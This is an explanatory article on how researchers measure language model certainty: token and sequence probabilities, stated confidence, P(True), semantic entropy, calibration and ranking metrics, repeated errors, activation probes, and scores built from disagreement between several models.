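# Measuring language model certainty with several models or with internal activations

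## How is a language model's certainty measured with one model?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, and it will answer a question whether or not the answer is right. Wrong answers are usually as fluent as right ones, so a user who cannot check the facts needs some other sign of which answers to trust. Researchers call the search for such signs uncertainty quantification. A confidence signal is any number or statement used to predict whether a model's answer is correct.

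The simplest measures of a language model's certainty use only one model's outputs: the probabilities it computes for its own words, the confidence it states when asked, its judgment of whether its own answer is correct, or the agreement among several of its answers to the same question. All four can indicate high confidence when the answer is wrong. Some researchers try to improve on these measures by comparing or combining several models, and others by reading a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Both groups use terms and metrics from the work on single models' outputs.

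### How a model arrives at a probability

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are word pieces often three or four characters long. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for the token from its current vector and those of the tokens before it, using weights (parameters) fixed in training. This new vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Anyone with the model's files can easily record hidden states. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, saved the last token's activations at each layer of open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Methods that measure certainty from activations start with such recordings.

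After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the newest token into a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The constant T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unmodified distribution. A lower T concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and a higher T spreads it out. The software then draws one token at random from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

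### Token and sequence probability

The confidence signal that takes the least computation is a by-product of this procedure. If the answer is a single token, the signal can be the probability of the top token or the entropy of the whole distribution, H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Moore and colleagues used both measures.

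Certainty is harder to measure for longer answers. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it usually falls as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of about 0.35, and twenty give about 0.12, though the model was no less sure at any step. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or its reciprocal, perplexity. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this correction amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes about right.

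Differences in wording are a bigger problem than differences in length. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. The first two make the same claim, though, and together they have a probability of 0.9. Counting them as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the original entropy came from uncertainty about phrasing.

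The 0.9 is still the probability that this model, with this prompt, will produce text saying that Paris is the capital of France, not the probability that the claim is true. Training fits the model's probabilities to text that people wrote, so a mistake that people often repeat is a likely continuation.

Still, the two kinds of probability can match closely when the format leaves no room for paraphrase. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options to Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, so roughly 80% of the options to which they gave a probability of 80% were correct. The result was sensitive to details that shouldn't matter much. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered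 both accuracy and calibration.

The result also held for models that had only been pretrained on text, whereas the models people chat with have been trained further. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, made the probabilities look badly calibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of this on three tests. Moore and colleagues compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of 15 open models and found that calibration was significantly worse after the tuning.

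### Asking the model

A user who sees only text can ask the model, "How confident are you, from 0 to 100%?" The answer is called stated or verbalized confidence, and this method works with any model and any interface. However, the model generates the answer as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities described above. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) given a minimal prompt state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. It also reports that the entropy of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

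Commercial models give more varied confidence figures, but these are also biased. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. A user therefore cannot correct the figures by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the error depends on how hard the questions are, which the user often does not know.

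Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True), a method that combines asking a model about its answer with measuring its token probabilities. The model first answers a question. In a second prompt, the experimenter repeats the question, shows the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The experimenter then records the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its confidence, regardless of which letter it would write. Since both options are single tokens, the probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer.

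With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples from the same task made it reasonably well calibrated, though this corrected the size of the probabilities more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. The researchers improved the separation by sampling five answers, listing them all in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asking the model about one of them. This helped a good deal on short-answer tasks, but less on code and written-out mathematical solutions.

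In the study, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This suggests why self-assessment is hard. A model samples answers that it already rates as plausible, so the errors among them are the ones it is least able to detect.

### Agreement among samples

The fourth signal is how much a model's answers agree when it answers the same question several times. Generation is random, so the answers can differ, and closer agreement indicates that the model is in some sense more certain.

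Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency as a way to raise accuracy. They had a model reason through each problem 40 times and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. As a confidence signal, self-consistency means the share of samples that agree with the majority answer. The paper reported that this share tracked accuracy closely and proposed it as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

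Counting matches works when the answers are numbers or letters. Free-text answers can express the same meaning in different words, so Kuhn and colleagues devised semantic entropy, which is calculated in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question from one model.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, in the context of the question, each entails the other. A second, usually smaller model trained to detect entailment makes this judgement.
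3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version of semantic entropy that needs no token probabilities. It estimates p(c), the probability of group c, as the fraction of samples in that group. In the paper's experiments, it did about as well as the original.

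Suppose a model answers "Who was the third president of the United States?" ten times. Seven answers mean Thomas Jefferson, in various wordings, two mean James Monroe and one means John Adams. The fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Other splits of ten samples compare as follows.

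| Sizes of the meaning groups | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The middle rows show that self-consistency depends only on the size of the largest group, while semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining answers divide. In the top row, the two measures agree, and their scores are the same whether all ten answers mean Jefferson or all ten mean Monroe. A wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample, called a self-consistent error, therefore gets the best possible score. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

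The grouping step makes mistakes too. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment model was right about 93% of the time on one question set and 96% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The grouping step put them in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know, and the entailment model doesn't have that information.

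### How researchers score a signal

A confidence signal should have two separate properties. It should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. It should also give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

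ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of zero is perfect. ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, as Moore and colleagues note, so values from papers with different groupings are only roughly comparable.

The standard measure for ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

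A model can have a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives 99% and 98% confidence to two right answers, and 96% and 95% to two wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1.0 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But its mean confidence is 97% and its accuracy is 50%, so with all four answers in one group its ECE is 0.47. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The first model is more useful because its scores can be corrected. Anyone with some labelled answers can learn that "98% or more" means right and "96% or less" means wrong, and rescaling the scores this way keeps the answers in the same order. Rescaling can't make the second model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, because they are all the same.

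In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13 of them, the model attempted the remaining 87 and settled nine.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Share settled |
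|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine of the 87 problems. The ECE was very poor, at 0.513, but the AUROC was 0.714 because the share of problems solved rises down the table until the last row, which holds a single problem. The ranking would have helped a mathematician decide where to spend a computing budget, since the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or above and 5 of the other 70. However, the model was forecasting whether it could solve a problem, which is different from confidence in an answer it has already given. With only nine successes, the AUROC could also easily have been somewhat higher or lower.

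A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Khaitan and colleagues obtained 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that a stated probability of 50% on every conjecture would have scored. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same score to the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than the study's calibrated-random baseline.

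A semantic entropy of 0.80 nats can be converted to an expected accuracy only by fitting the relationship on labelled data, because semantic entropy is not a probability. Researchers therefore mostly judge it by how well it ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on five question sets with six open chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its mean AUROC was 0.790, meaning that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one in about four pairs out of five. The mean AUROC was 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). P(True) seemed to improve with model size in these tests, so it may trail semantic entropy by less in the much stronger models that have appeared since.

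With a ranking of answers by confidence, a user can have the system abstain, meaning decline to answer, when the confidence signal is too low. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible confidence threshold. Suppose a model answers ten questions and, from most to least confident, gets four right, one wrong, two right and three wrong. At full coverage, the risk is 40%. Dropping the two least confident answers leaves two errors in eight, a risk of 25%. Keeping only the four most confident answers reduces coverage to 40% and risk to zero.

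*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy at 90% and 80% coverage, along with the area under the whole curve, where lower is better. Unlike AUROC, these figures also depend on the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time has low risk at any threshold, even with a worthless signal. The figures therefore allow a fair comparison of signals on one model, but they can mislead in comparisons between models.

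### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, such as the roll of a fair die, and remains however much data one collects. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives these classical definitions.

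Language model researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" more loosely. Hamidieh and colleagues use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean the spread of one model's answers to a question, which they compute as one minus the average similarity between sampled answers. They use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether this model is the right one to rely on for that question. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) similarly treats semantic entropy as a measure of "aleatoric semantic uncertainty".

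By the classical definition, much of this spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. For example, a model asked who the third US president was may sometimes answer Jefferson and sometimes Monroe. The correct answer is not random, and more or better training data could make the model's answers consistent. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

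The looser usage does make a practical distinction between uncertainty that one can estimate by sampling a single model repeatedly and uncertainty that one cannot. A model that answers "Monroe" ten times out of ten has no aleatoric uncertainty in this sense. The remaining doubt is about the model, and getting the same answer from it again does not help measure that doubt.

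## What do single-model signals miss?

Agreement among samples works as a confidence signal only if a model's wrong answers vary, but many don't. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answered "baseball" all three times it was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. The correct answer is football, but self-consistency and semantic entropy would assign this error as much confidence as a well-remembered fact.

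### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave a formal definition of these self-consistent errors. It starts from the model's greedy answer, the one it generates when the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. The researchers then draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if the greedy answer r_g is wrong and

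r_1 ≡ r_2 ≡ … ≡ r_15 ≡ r_g

where ≡ means that two answers entail each other, the test that Kuhn and colleagues used for semantic entropy. Every other error is inconsistent, even if 14 samples repeat it and only one differs.

Fifteen matching samples do not prove that the model would never answer differently. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability p on each draw, all 15 draws give that answer with probability p^15, which is 0.86 for p = 0.99, 0.46 for p = 0.95 and 0.035 for p = 0.8. The low temperature also makes matching answers more likely. For single-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so a split of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.94 and 0.06. The chance of 15 matching answers then rises from 3.5% to about 40%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent would probably have varied at temperature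 1.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine instruction-tuned models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but checking whether a model's answers agree would miss a larger share of them. The researchers suggest that the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from the supervised stage of training, but they did not test either explanation.

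The size of that share depends on the model and on the definition of repetition. Darshan and colleagues took only three samples per question and counted an error as repeated when all three were wrong and at least two of them matched. By this looser test, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 62–67% of its errors and Qwen2.5-7B 59–77%, depending on the question set. Two diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right, differed widely. LLaDA 8B repeated 65–77% of its errors and Dream 7B only 16–30%, so diffusion doesn't explain Dream's low figure. The two models both failed on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of these and Dream on 84, so one model can repeat an error on a question where another model's wrong answers vary.

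Newer models that reason at length before they answer are right more often, but their remaining errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights and the training identical. He sampled eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to it match:

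C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four samples are wrong, three of them with "12" and one with "15", C is 6/12, or 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.133. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model. The two modes fail on different problems, and that alone could explain the increase, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Nine comparisons had enough such problems, and C was higher with reasoning in all nine.

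Token probability was an even less stable signal in these tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when reasoning was on.

High agreement among a model's samples can therefore be a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, one overconfident frontier model was wrong on 48% of the questions where its agreement was 0.8 or higher. Althoubi identifies the model as GPT-4.1 and points out that students on a graduate course submitted the runs independently, without a record of the exact model versions, so the 48% is a rough figure. Shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that the samples had agreed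 partly on a position in the list rather than on the content of an answer.

### Detection on matched sets of errors

To measure how much harder self-consistent errors are to detect, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, which made the comparison a fair test of the probe. The probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, followed by the range on self-consistent errors over four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and both datasets.

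| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, range over 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.69–0.79 |

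Semantic entropy's AUROC falls almost entirely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. These errors have the lowest possible entropy, so a right answer can only tie with them or look less certain. If 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy, each tie would count half and the AUROC would be 0.46. A few scores are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers computed entropy from ten samples rather than the 15 that defined the errors.

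Darshan and colleagues note the same circularity in their own data. Disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.80–0.96 on errors that varied and 0.34–0.55 on repeated ones, but they had used nearly the same statistic to sort the errors and to score them. They kept the sorting and changed the score, first to word overlap between whole responses and then to the distance between the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with the first measure and 0.08–0.26 with the second, but it remained positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both measures still compare samples, so they are not fully independent of the sorting.

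Another test on the two diffusion models avoided that problem by using a single generation. A classifier received only the record of how the answer formed, such as the step at which each token became fixed and the model's confidence just before. For LLaDA, repeated errors were still harder to detect, by 0.09 to 0.12 in AUROC. For Dream, the gap had the same direction on all three datasets but was statistically significant on only one. The AUROC for repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79, so the record does contain some information about them.

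The other rows of the table are more informative than the semantic entropy row because their methods don't compare samples. Token probability was bound to do somewhat worse, since an answer that appears in every sample must have a high probability. The probe didn't have this limitation, yet its score fell by 0.133 when it was trained on the same dataset and by 0.179 when it was trained on the other one. This indicates that a model's hidden states for repeated errors are more like those for correct answers than its hidden states for other errors are. Tan and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding a second model's hidden states.

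Semantic entropy remains a strong method for detecting inconsistent errors. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in the eight tests, and in three of them it did better than the probe trained on the other dataset. It needs no labelled answers, and the only other model it needs is a small one to judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

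### Several right answers, or an unclear question

Samples can also disagree when they are all correct. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Both answers are right, but the semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With N equally likely right answers, the entropy is ln N. Token probability has the same defect, because each right answer gets only 1/N of the probability.

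Single-model signals can miss ambiguity in a question. Suppose a user asks "When did the war end?" without saying which war. A model may assume the Second World War and answer "1945" every time. All the signals then indicate high confidence, even though the user may have meant another war.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested both effects on 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 wrote and human annotators checked. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another accepted any of several answers, and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. The researchers scored 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

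Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much accuracy improves as one discards the least confident answers first:

PRR = (A_signal − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share discarded, up to 75%. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random ordering scores 0. These are the averages over the five models for three of the methods.

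| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse when the test included questions with several right answers or ambiguous questions. When there were several right answers, uncertainty scores for correct responses rose and overlapped more with the scores for errors. On ambiguous questions, uncertainty scores were lower than on other questions that the models got wrong. The grading for ambiguous questions was strict, since a response counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification, and the models almost never did so unprompted. But because they rarely ask, a user would need a warning from the confidence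 signal.

A single uncertainty score does not distinguish between these three situations, which call for different responses. A system that lacks the knowledge should abstain or look the answer up. If the question is unclear, it should ask what the user meant, and if several answers are right, it can give any of them. Combining two signals from the same model helps little when both are wrong in the same direction. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with the similarity in meaning between samples, had the best PRR on single-answer questions, at 0.644. When several answers were right, its PRR fell to 0.392, below that of both semantic entropy and plain sequence probability.

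### Stated confidence and the model's activations

A model's stated confidence can also omit information that is present in its activations. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models write out solutions to problems from MATH-500 and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers also trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for self-consistency over five samples, 0.72 for P(True) and 0.67 for stated confidence.

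Unlike the other methods, the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled solutions. The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks, without labels, for a direction in the same hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Its AUROC was 0.72, no better than P(True). Still, labels could not have helped the stated ratings in the same way, because rescaling cannot separate right and wrong solutions that are both rated 5.

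The 0.95 is also the probe's highest AUROC. On the same 200 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a smaller test on 89 problems, it reached only 0.80 for Qwen2.5-3B itself. The activations carry information about correctness in these models, but the amount varies considerably.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined how that information relates to the confidence a model states. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%. The weights of each probe form a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0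 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes it was below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the probes' directions were hardly more aligned than random ones would be. Accuracy and stated confidence can still be correlated, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

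The cosine between the two directions depended heavily on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a direction for each quantity in a simpler way, by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, the cosine rose to +0.26 in the later layers. When the prompt also asked it to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for a solution was apparently enough to cause the change.

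They then used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. During generation, they added a vector to the activations to raise or lower that confidence, choosing the vector's strength so that the stated confidence would match the probe's estimate of accuracy. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B.

All of Miao and Ungar's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gap may be narrower in stronger models. Goloburda and colleagues found that stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 on single-answer questions, compared with 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. Outside researchers cannot record GPT-4.1's activations to test whether a probe would do better.

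Some of the missing information is available without a probe. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, report a similar gap in activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. When they asked four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters to write a confidence from 0 to 100, the stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. They then repeated the question with five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", and measured the probability of each label instead of having the oracle write one. The probability of "very high" had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81. It was the most likely label for almost every answer, right or wrong, but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was right.

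## How can disagreement between models be turned into an uncertainty score?

A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine answers named Elkie Brooks and one named Chris Rea, the correct singer, so the wrong answer had a self-consistency of 0.9. Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller model from another company, answered Chris Rea all ten times.

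If the question has a single right answer, the disagreement shows that at least one of the models is wrong, though not which one. Llama's own samples gave little sign that anything was wrong. To use disagreement as a confidence signal, one needs a number for how strongly the models disagree. Some researchers compute this number from the similarity between individual answers, and others from the difference between the models' whole distributions of answers. Either way, the models answer without seeing each other's replies, unlike in a debate.

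### Comparing one model's answers with the others'

Hamidieh and colleagues start with the model whose answer a user wants to check, which they call the reference model. They draw n answers r_1, …, r_n from it and n answers from each of m other models, where q_ij is the j-th answer of model i. A function s measures how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. They then compute aleatoric uncertainty (AU), total uncertainty (TU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU):

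AU = 1 − (1 / n²) Σ_k Σ_j s(r_k, r_j)

TU = 1 − (1 / (m n²)) Σ_i Σ_k Σ_j s(r_k, q_ij)

EU = TU − AU

AU is, as before, the spread of the reference model's own answers. TU is one minus the mean similarity between its answers and those of the other models. EU is TU minus AU, the part of the disagreement with other models that the reference model's own inconsistency does not explain.

In this example, s is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and three models each answer a question twice. The reference model answers A and A, the second model answers B and B, and the third answers C and A. The reference model's two answers match, so AU is 0. Pairing each of its answers with each of the second model's gives four pairs, none of which match. Two of the four pairs with the third model's answers match, so the mean similarity across models is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. TU and EU are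 therefore both 0.75. If all six answers were A, then AU, TU and EU would all be 0, even if A were wrong.

The subtraction comes from a thought experiment. Imagine an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution of right answers. One could measure how far the reference model is from the ideal by how much more its answers resemble each other than they resemble the ideal model's answers:

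D = mean similarity(reference, reference) − mean similarity(reference, ideal)

A model that always repeats the same wrong answer has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the ideal model, so D is 1. Nobody has the ideal model, so Hamidieh and colleagues replace it with the average over a set of real models. This assumes that those models' pooled answers follow the true distribution. The assumption fails when the models have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same questions. In that case, EU measures distance from a shared mistake.

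EU is also hard to interpret when the reference model is inconsistent. Suppose it answers A half the time and B half the time, while every other model always answers A. Its similarity with itself and its similarity with the others are both 0.5, so EU is 0 even though the models behave differently. The paper's appendix states that D is zero only if the two distributions match. This example shows that the claim needs a further condition, and the proof that follows it adds one, that the two models be equally consistent.

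TU doesn't have this problem. In the example it is 0.5, because half of the reference model's answers differ from those of the other models. TU is EU plus AU, and adding AU cancels the self-similarity term in EU, leaving a simple average over pairs of answers from different models. When s is always 0 or 1, TU is the share of those pairs that differ in meaning. For the song, counting matches this way gives Llama an AU of 0.18 and a TU of 0.90. Xue and colleagues, who used an entailment model's graded scores instead of exact matches, obtained 0.183 and 0.922.

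### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used each in turn as the reference model. They measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings of the answers, and used Llama-3-70B to judge whether the answers were correct. To keep the comparison fair, they computed each score from ten answers: ten from the reference model for AU, and two from each of the five models for TU.

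The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over the five reference models.

| Task | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a text) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (questions typed into Google) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
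| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (questions, some of them ambiguous) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

TU has a higher average than AU on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on WMT16. EU alone performs close to chance on most tasks, but it helps identify wrong answers that the reference model gives consistently. When the researchers pooled all the tasks and sorted the answers by AU, wrong answers had higher EU than right ones in the third with the lowest AU, and the difference shrank as AU rose. Even in the lowest 5%, where the reference model was most consistent, wrong answers had significantly higher EU.

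Drawing more samples from the same model was not a good substitute for using several models. On TriviaQA, raising the number of answers from five to 20 improved the AUROC of AU by 0.01 to 0.06, to at most 0.84. With one answer from each of the five models, TU had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93.

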